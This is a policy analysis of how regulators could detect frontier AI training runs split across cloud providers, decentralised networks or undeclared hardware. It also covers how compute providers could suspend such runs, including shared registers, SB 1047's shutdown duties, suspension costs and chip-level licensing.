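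Inspectors would therefore need a reliable way to separate inference from training at each provider. If customers could pass training off as other work, billing totals would still identify the largest customers, so Rahman and Tajdari go too far in arguing that the defence would fail entirely. But if just one of the five providers wrongly cleared its part of the run, the combined total would fall to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the threshold.

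### The largest decentralised runs

Seferis and Fist admitted that their method fails in one case, when the parts of a run can train with almost no communication. They thought that even a thousandfold reduction in traffic would leave enough to detect. The experiments they cited used four servers and models of at most a billion parameters.

Decentralised training has since grown considerably. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each using at least eight Nvidia B200s. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's similarly sized Llama 2, which had trained on nearly twice as many tokens. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the Import AI newsletter, called it a model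 people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

The table compares it with other decentralised runs and with xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run in late 2025. The compute figures for the first three runs are based on six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Training compute | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Computing about 82% of the time |
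| Psyche Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | – |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Computing about 94.5% of the time |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | Early run only | About 65% of data-centre speed |
| Grok 4, for comparison | – | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Centralised |

The efficiency figures aren't directly comparable. The time spent computing doesn't account for progress lost when copies of the model drift apart. Covenant-72B's figure is also hard to reconcile with its other numbers. Each participant's compressed update would be about two gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them at the stated limit of 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes, but the paper reports 70 seconds for all communication. The limit may have applied to each GPU rather than to each participant. The discrepancy matters more for volunteers than for cloud customers because large data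 centres have faster connections.

*Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site TAO Daily, calls Orion-100B the largest decentralised run ever announced. It has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used only 48 Nvidia A100s in five American data centres. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports about 30% utilisation for these chips. At that rate, they would need more than three years to match Covenant-72B's compute and about 700 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, but the claim comes from its own press release announcing a public retraining.

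Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute and about half a percent of 10²⁶ FLOP. Import AI (2026) reported in January that Epoch AI had found the compute of decentralised runs growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two years, but would take about five years to close a thousandfold gap with frontier runs. Epoch AI cautioned that catching up would take enormous resources, and volunteers may not have enough hardware to offer.

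These projects are an imperfect guide to what a large company could do, because a developer that rented five clusters would have more chips, better connections and only five sites to coordinate. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a form of DiLoCo that can use spare compute wherever it is and combine two generations of Google's TPUs in one run. A well-funded developer can probably solve the technical problems, so the main obstacle to a five-way split may be arranging the contracts and avoiding notice.

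Decentralised training also makes traffic a weaker signal. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged full gradients at every step. To detect that, a regulator would need a much lower traffic threshold than it would for the thousandfold reduction Seferis and Fist discussed. More companies would then exceed the threshold just by copying datasets or backups between clouds. Developers also have honest reasons to train at several sites, such as limited electricity at each one, so an exchange of training data by itself is no longer good evidence of evasion.

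Volunteer projects create another problem for customer checks. No single customer rented Covenant-72B's hardware, and participants could join without anyone's approval. A provider that checked a participant would have found a small customer with eight or more accelerators. In this case the organisers published what they were doing, so a regulator could have contacted them directly.

### What a shared register would need

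A register has to recognise the same customer at different providers. Seferis and Fist suggest reporting customers by identifiers instead of legal names. Each provider must assign the same identifier to the same company, and to subsidiaries under the same control. Banks already use a 20-character Legal Entity Identifier for companies, which could serve as a starting point. A customer that used a separate front company at each provider would still appear as a different customer at each one, so the register depends on checks on who owns each company.

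Providers also need a common measure. If they assumed 34% utilisation instead of 40%, the register would show 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the example run, and nobody would investigate. It would be safer for providers to report the chip type, chip-hours and dates, and for one body to calculate the FLOP. The dates would help investigators recognise a sequential split, because each part would begin soon after the last one ended.

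Reports must cover workloads well below the legal threshold, or none of the five parts of a split run would appear in the register. They must also be frequent enough to arrive while the run is under way. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposed that cloud providers report each customer's total compute use twice a year, but a 90-day run that began in January would end before a report at the end of June. Monthly reports would leave time to act before such a run finished.

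Sending these reports to a public body is more practical than having providers share them with each other, because competitors that exchanged figures on their largest customers might break competition law. In the US, an ongoing requirement for providers to send customer records to that body might need an act of Congress because of the Stored Communications Act. If a run were split across countries, the national bodies involved would need an agreement to compare their records.

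Replacing customers' names with identifiers would do little to protect commercial secrets, because so few companies rent tens of thousands of accelerators. Anyone who saw an entry for 32,500 H100s could probably guess whose it was. The receiving body could limit access to individual entries and alert investigators only when a customer's total crossed the threshold. Providers could also use secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that would let them add up their figures without revealing them to one another. With fewer than ten providers and a few figures from each, the calculation would take little computing power, but agreeing on the identifiers to use in it would be harder.

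### Linked data centres in the November 2026 rule

The US export rule of November 2026 already covers one kind of splitting. Its threshold for serving restricted companies, such as those based in China, is equivalent to about 758 H100s. According to Legal 500, this threshold applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers", including digitally linked ones, when they operate as a unified pool. A cloud company therefore can't avoid the rule by spreading a restricted customer's chips across several of its buildings.

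The rule also counts all restricted customers of a data centre together. Ten Chinese companies with 100 H100s each would jointly exceed the threshold, although none would alone.

The test is less clear when the customer creates the link. Suppose two unrelated data centres each rent chips to a restricted company, which uses its own software to connect the chips and train one model. The chips work together, but neither operator manages a shared pool, and the operators might be unaware of each other. The definition of linked data centres could arguably cover this arrangement, but an exporter needs a licence only if it knows, or has reason to know, of the prohibited use, and the rule doesn't set up a register where it could find this out.

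This gap is fairly small for frontier training. Even if splitting the run caused no slowdown, five clusters just at the threshold would take about two years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, whereas Seferis and Fist expect a developer to finish within 18 months. The gap matters more for smaller models and for inference, which needs little coordination between sites.

Like the rest of the rule, the linked-data-centre test doesn't cover domestic training, so an American developer could split the example run among five American providers without triggering it.

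### In-house, foreign and undeclared hardware

A developer can also do part of the run on hardware it doesn't rent from a cloud provider. If it performed 60% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run in its own data centre and rented the rest, a register of cloud customers would show only 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Lawmakers can close this gap in law by requiring every large operator to report its own use as well. But the regulator would then be adding a cloud provider's billing record to a figure the developer calculated itself, and checking that figure would require the audits and independent sensors already described.

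Foreign hardware raises the question of which government can require a report. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that states can enforce rules more easily on data centres in their own territory than on those abroad. They counted the public cloud regions (groups of connected data centres near one city) of six large American and Chinese providers in October 2023.

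| Location | Regions with GPUs | Regions with A100s | Regions with H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, excluding Hong Kong | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| United States | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| Rest of the world | 52 | 21 | 1 |
| Total | 101 | 48 | 9 |

Outside the US, only the Netherlands had a region with H100s, the newest of these chips. A developer that wanted to leave American jurisdiction in 2023 would have found few public clouds abroad with the best hardware. This is weaker evidence about late 2026, after three more years of construction and chip exports. The census also counted regions rather than chips, and left out Google's TPUs and companies' private clusters. Providers kept the number of GPUs in each region confidential, and the experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed couldn't or wouldn't give figures.

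A register that covered 99% of the world's AI compute could still leave out enough for four training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, each lasting 90 days. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that all the AI chips deployed in late 2025 could together perform about 2 × 10²² FLOP per second at peak, which would be 6 × 10²¹ at 30% utilisation. Each run would need about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or roughly 0.2% of the latter figure. This calculation is pessimistic, since the missing chips would probably have many owners, but a high percentage of coverage would give little assurance on its own.

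Rahman's simulations suggest that a determined developer could exceed current training thresholds by using scattered clusters, each too small to fall under proposed monitoring rules. The estimated hardware cost for 10²⁵ FLOP is about three times the usual amount. This estimate extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, so it becomes very uncertain for larger runs. Rahman also rates possible countermeasures.

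| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Registering clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

Rahman rejects bandwidth limits because they would place an extreme burden on everyone else. He also gives traffic monitoring a low rating, while Seferis and Fist rely partly on traffic between sites, but the two papers consider different evaders. A cloud provider can connect traffic to a particular customer and cluster, while an internet company would have to pick out a modest encrypted stream from the traffic of millions of households and businesses.

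Scattering the hardware makes the other methods more effective. The developer needs more chips in total, so more are likely to be missing from a registry. It also needs more people to buy, install and repair them, and any of those people could report the operation. Location checks would have chips answer signals from servers at known places, and the delay would limit how far away a chip could be, because no signal travels faster than light. Current chips lack this feature, and manufacturers can't add it to many of those already in use.

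The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, concludes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that these methods together make it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep such an operation secret. Nobody has tested the methods together, and MIRI has drafted an international agreement that depends on this conclusion being true. The claim is more convincing for a private company than for a government, which can refuse to let inspectors in and recruit staff who are unlikely to talk.

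## Suspending a run

A compute provider can stop almost any customer's training run by switching off the machines, because it controls the building, the power and the network. It is harder to do this without destroying the customer's work, cutting off other people who depend on the same machines, or acting on a forged order. The provider can also shut down only its own hardware, so a customer with a copy of its model elsewhere can try to continue there.

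### The steps of a suspension

A provider could suspend a large run in seven steps:

1. Authenticate the order, by contacting the sender through a channel agreed in advance and checking that the sender has the legal authority to give it.
2. Map the customer to its machines, using billing and scheduler records to list every accelerator, storage system and account it has.
3. Block traffic between those machines and the outside world, while leaving the links inside the cluster working.
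4. Let the customer's software save a last checkpoint, or seal the most recent one by blocking all access to it.
5. End the jobs and stop the scheduler from starting new ones.
6. Revoke the customer's passwords and access keys, and lock its storage.
7. Confirm that the machines are idle.

The provider should isolate the network before it warns the customer. A ten-terabyte checkpoint takes about 13 minutes to send over a 100-gigabit connection, so an hour's notice would give the customer plenty of time to copy the model to another company's data centre. Revoking access keys alone does not stop a run, because a job that has already started can continue without anybody logging in.

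A provider can't easily save a checkpoint on the customer's behalf. During training, each accelerator may hold only part of the newest weights, and the provider would need the customer's software to put the parts together. If the customer refuses to cooperate, the provider can still seal the last checkpoint in storage without reading it. The customer then loses any training done since that checkpoint.

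An honest provider can confirm that a run has stopped from power draw and network traffic, which both fall sharply when it ends. A regulator that doesn't trust the operator needs its own evidence, such as readings from an independent sensor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave the building. Inspectors could start doing this immediately if they had access. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* also proposes that inspectors use the logs of jobs and experiments that AI companies already keep. Those logs would help most with a company that has agreed to stop, since a company that hasn't could leave jobs out.

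### Choosing what to stop

The narrower the suspension, the more the provider has to know about the customer's work.

| What stops | What the provider must know | What else is likely to stop |
|---|---|---|
| An account | Which accounts belong to the customer | Everything the customer runs there, including services for its own users |
| One workload | Which machines are working on it | Little, if the job has its own machines |
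| A deployed model | Which machines hold a copy of that model | Other work on the same machines |
| A whole cluster | Which machines form the cluster | Every other customer's work on it |

Heim and colleagues rate account-level action "highly feasible" because providers control their hardware physically and through management software, and already use this control widely. A provider can end a workload without understanding what it does.

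A compute provider would struggle to stop a particular model because it doesn't look inside the model file or the software that loads it. If a court banned one model, the customer could run a copy under another name, and the provider would see only another inference job. Heim and colleagues therefore rule out model-level action for now, though they think it may become possible "with some technical effort". A company that sells access to a particular model as its own service can stop it more easily because it knows which machines run that model, but Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider.

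Heim and colleagues also suggest less drastic measures. A provider could refuse compute until a developer shows that it has notified the government, slow the customer's access, end only the suspicious workload, or reduce the number of chips. They compare a temporary limit to a bank holding a transaction for review. Removing half the chips would let most of the customer's business continue during an investigation, but a forbidden run could also continue at about half speed.

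### The duties in SB 1047

An order to suspend a customer needs a legal basis. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that Executive Order 14110 and the draft Commerce rules allowed the US government to require providers to cut off foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity. The government had no explicit authority to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might cause harm later, and these powers did not cover domestic customers. Heim and colleagues wanted formal rules on when a developer may use compute at a given scale, a channel between providers and regulators, and a process for appeals.

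California's legislature tried to supply part of this in August 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required the operator of a large computing cluster to have written procedures for any customer using enough compute to train a "covered model". The operator would have had to:

- obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, means and source of payment, email address and telephone number;
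- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- repeat these checks each time the customer used that much compute again;
- keep the IP addresses used for access, with dates and times;
- keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources the customer was using to train or operate its models.

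Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, as CalMatters records.

The shutdown duty applied to computing resources, which a provider can switch off without knowing what is running on them. A June draft covered only resources used to train a covered model, but the final bill covered those used to train or operate any model under the customer's control. A provider would therefore also have needed to be able to stop inference.

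Until 2027, a covered model was one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of over $10 million. Because of the cost condition, whether a model was covered depended partly on the rental price of compute. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million H100-hours, so the run costs more than $100 million only if an H100-hour costs more than $1.43. Developers were to use average market prices, but R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* objected that cloud customers negotiate individual prices and discounts, which makes an average hard to determine.

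The definition of a cluster left a larger gap because it required a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, the same high threshold as in Executive Order 14110. An operator with 40,000 H100s would have had no duties, even though a customer could use those chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 73 days.

The penalties for operators were small. A first violation would have carried a penalty of up to $50,000, and related violations up to $10 million in total. At $5 per chip-hour, a 100,000-chip cluster earns $50,000 in six minutes and $10 million in 20 hours. A developer whose violation caused harm, or an imminent threat to public safety, could have faced a penalty of 10% of its model's training compute cost, or $35 million for a $350 million run.

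### Arguments over the shutdown duty

*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill's June draft, called the draft's requirements "not onerous". They applied only to very expensive models, and a developer had to be able to shut down only the models it controlled. The committee assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would contain no permanent kill switch.

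That assurance was about the developer's duty. The operator's duty in the final bill could have applied to an open model that a customer had downloaded and was running on a rented cluster. The operator would have been able to shut down the machines even though the model had no shutdown mechanism of its own. This seems reasonable in an emergency, since a provider can already close the account and would only have to prepare to do so quickly.

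The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), signed by a coalition of business groups, argued that the customer checks and the "kill switch" violated customers' privacy and security and would drive them away from US-based cloud companies. The privacy complaint is stronger against keeping seven years of records than against the shutdown, which requires no new information about the customer. The worry about customers leaving is more serious, although few other providers could supply a frontier developer.

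The best objection was about who could order a shutdown. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2024), a digital-rights group, wrote that the March version did not make clear how state officials and law enforcement could demand one. It feared "troublesome government control" over models that people were using lawfully. The June draft partly addressed this by allowing a court to order a full shutdown only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final bill required a shutdown capability and let the attorney general seek an injunction, but its sections on operators' duties and penalties contained no procedure for ordering an operator to cut off a customer.

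### Stopping a customer who objects

Cloud companies have cut off large customers that wanted to stay. In January 2021, Amazon Web Services gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before suspending its account over violent posts. Amazon offered to preserve Parler's data and help it move. Parler sued, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and the site took about five weeks to return with another host.

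Microsoft took a narrower measure in September 2025, when it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it relied on its own business records and did not look at the customer's content. A provider can therefore suspend part of an account without inspecting code or data, if it can use other evidence to identify which services to stop.

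These cases show that providers are able and sometimes willing to act, but they provide little evidence of how cleanly a provider could stop a frontier training run on a cluster of 100,000 chips, because neither customer was running one.

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own training. OpenAI later restarted its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, which it had put on hold. These pauses suggest that a frontier developer can stop training for days or weeks and then resume.

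A developer's ability to suspend its own run doesn't show that a provider could suspend it over the developer's objection. The developer's engineers know which jobs to stop, can save a checkpoint at a convenient moment, and have no reason to smuggle out a copy first. A provider may have to identify the machines from outside while the developer's staff and lawyers resist. If the developer owns the data centre, a regulator may have no separate provider to give the order to, and would need inspectors in the building or some control over its chips or electricity.

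### What a stop costs

The direct cost of a suspension has two parts, idle chips and lost work:

cost = (chips × hourly price × hours stopped) + (chips × hourly price × hours since the last checkpoint)

For 100,000 GPUs, each dollar of the hourly price per GPU adds $2.4 million per day. The table uses an assumed loss of two hours of the cluster's work. It uses the $5 that Heim and Egan assumed for an H100 in 2023, and also $2 for comparison, because rental prices change and large customers negotiate discounts.

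| Length of stop | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | Cost at $5 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| One day | $5.2 million | $13 million |
| One week | $34 million | $85 million |
| 30 days | $144 million | $361 million |

At the higher price, the lost work costs $1 million, which is most of the cost of a one-hour stop but a very small share of the cost of a month-long one. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 100,000 H100s about 29 days at 40% utilisation, so suspending them for 30 days costs roughly as much as the entire run.

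The provider could reduce the loss by renting the idle chips to someone else, though it would then have to take them back before the customer could resume. The formula also leaves out the harm from falling behind competitors, which may worry a frontier developer more than the rent. A law that allowed temporary suspensions would have to settle who pays if the investigation finds nothing wrong.

### Users and the power grid

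Suspending a whole account can harm people unconnected to the training run. If the developer also serves its models from the same cluster, the hospitals, banks and software companies that use those models lose the service. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but it did not explicitly require this of cluster operators, who would often know less about who depended on the model.

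One way to limit the harm is to stop training and let serving continue. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses making AI companies reserve a share of their compute for outside customers. If the share were 100%, frontier training would have to stop, and any chips the customers didn't need would stand idle. The two main weaknesses, according to the paper, are that a company could generate training data for later use and that its researchers could continue to make inference more efficient. A regulator would also have to check that the remaining work was inference for customers.

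In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues likewise prefer to move resources away from the riskiest research if AI progress has to slow down. This would avoid much of the cost of idle chips, but it suits a slowdown planned over months better than an emergency, when nobody has time to sort the workloads.

A sudden stop could also disturb the electricity grid. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws roughly 100 megawatts, and most of that demand would disappear within seconds if the provider ended every job at once. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load in the eastern United States disconnected from the grid after a transmission fault, and grid operators had to bring the voltage back down, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Stopping one large cluster would remove much less load than that, but an order covering a whole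 company or country might remove a comparable amount.

The provider can avoid most of this problem by ending the jobs in stages. If it switched off 1,000 chips at a time over ten minutes, demand would fall by about one megawatt at each step. Even if all the chips kept working for the full ten minutes, they would complete only another 0.02% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

### Mistaken and malicious orders

Some suspensions will be wrong. A classifier may mislabel a lawful workload as training, or the provider may link an account to the wrong company. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned Nayara. Nayara argued in an Indian court that Microsoft had no right to do so, and Microsoft restored the services after about a week. Suspending a 100,000-GPU cluster for a week would cost $85 million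 at the higher price above, so a customer needs a quick way to appeal.

An appeal can come before or after the stop. Hearing the customer first prevents more mistakes but gives it time to copy the model. A workable compromise would be to isolate and preserve everything immediately, then require the government to justify the order to a judge within a day or two. The customer would lose some time but could resume from a sealed checkpoint if it won.

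The better the stop mechanism works, the more attractive it becomes to attackers. Someone who could forge an order or bribe an employee could halt a competitor's run or shut down a model that many businesses depend on. Heim and colleagues warn that an attack on a widely used model could disable dozens of critical services across a country. A provider could require two employees to approve any large shutdown, call the regulator back before acting, and rehearse the procedure on a few machines. Each check slows the response, so orders to stop a dangerous run might need different rules from orders to stop a model that serves hospitals.

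A government could misuse the mechanism with authentic orders, so technical checks on the sender's identity give no protection against this. Narrow legal grounds for suspension, published statistics and independent courts would protect better. Fist and colleagues want to avoid any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

### Copied checkpoints and relocation

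A suspension takes away the customer's compute, but it doesn't destroy the model. Developers keep backups in case of accidents, and some of these backups may be stored with another company or in another country. Sealing one provider's storage has no effect on those copies.

A copy is more valuable the further the run has progressed. A developer that loses its cluster at the start of a 10²⁶ FLOP run still needs nearly all the compute. If the run is 80% complete, the developer needs only another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which 20,000 H100s can supply in 29 days at 40% utilisation. Providers would therefore have to tell one another about suspensions, or another provider might unknowingly rent to the suspended customer.

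A finished model is much easier to move. One with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte and fits in the memory of two servers with eight H100s each. The owner would need many more servers to reach millions of users, so a suspension could still make the model less widely available, but it could not reliably prevent a small group from using the model.

A customer may also leave before a suspension order arrives. The Guardian reported that the Israeli unit moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the newspaper's first article, weeks before Microsoft disabled the services. A public investigation likewise warns any customer that fears a suspension.

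The hardest case is hardware that no regulator knows about. *Is a pause enforceable* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a summary of *How to Catch a GPU*, treats detecting hidden capacity as the problem that determines whether enforcement works.

### Chips that stop without a licence

A restriction built into the chip would still apply if the chip were moved to another building or country. Ansari compares several ways to build in such a restriction with the access control that providers already have.

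| Mechanism | How it would stop or limit a run | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's access control | The provider closes the account or withdraws chips | Currently deployable |
| Off switches inside the chip | Thousands of small blocks each disable part of the chip when an allowance runs out | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowdown or disabling | The chip slows down or stops if nobody renews its licence | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
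| Limits on connections between chips | Chips exchange data quickly only within an approved group | Speculative inside the chip; near-term for outside limits on cluster size |
| Joint approval | A large run starts only after every required party has signed | Speculative |

The off switches are the same security blocks that could count a chip's operations. To renew its allowance, each block sends a random number to the licensing authority, which signs it and returns it with a licence for a set amount of further computation. The block checks the signature against a public key built into the chip. To stop the chip, the authority withholds the next licence.

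Another proposal, "Offline Licensing", would reduce a GPU to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. Ansari notes that Intel already sells a product that unlocks processor features after purchase, so the idea has a commercial precedent. At 1% speed, 100,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. They could still run a small service or save a checkpoint, so throttling would be less destructive than switching them off.

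The length of the licence determines how quickly a stop takes effect. With 30-day licences, a cluster of 100,000 H100s that had just renewed could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run before its licences expired. Daily renewal would leave time for only about 3% of the run, but if the licensing system failed for more than a day, it could halt every cluster that depended on it, including those serving the public. An attacker could cause the same damage by blocking renewals.

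Limits on connections between chips target only work that needs many chips. One version would limit a chip's communication outside its approved group to less than one gigabyte per second, so a company could still run ordinary jobs within the group. Ansari found no analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training while permitting other large-scale computing. The measure would also become less effective as developers learn to train with less communication.

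Joint approval would protect against misuse by a single government, because no party could authorise a run alone. But if every party had to sign, any one of them could block a run by not answering. A majority rule would avoid that, but would let the majority stop another country's work. The unsolved problems Ansari lists include how to handle an unresponsive signatory, who holds the keys and who chooses the signatories.

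The political difficulty may be greater than the technical one. Whoever controls the licences could disable another country's AI industry in a trade dispute, and Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable. They could refuse to buy chips that need a licence, or keep using older ones. Even if states accepted the licences, a requirement built into new hardware would not affect the accelerators already in data centres. To stop those, a regulator would still need to find the data centre and someone there who would carry out the order.
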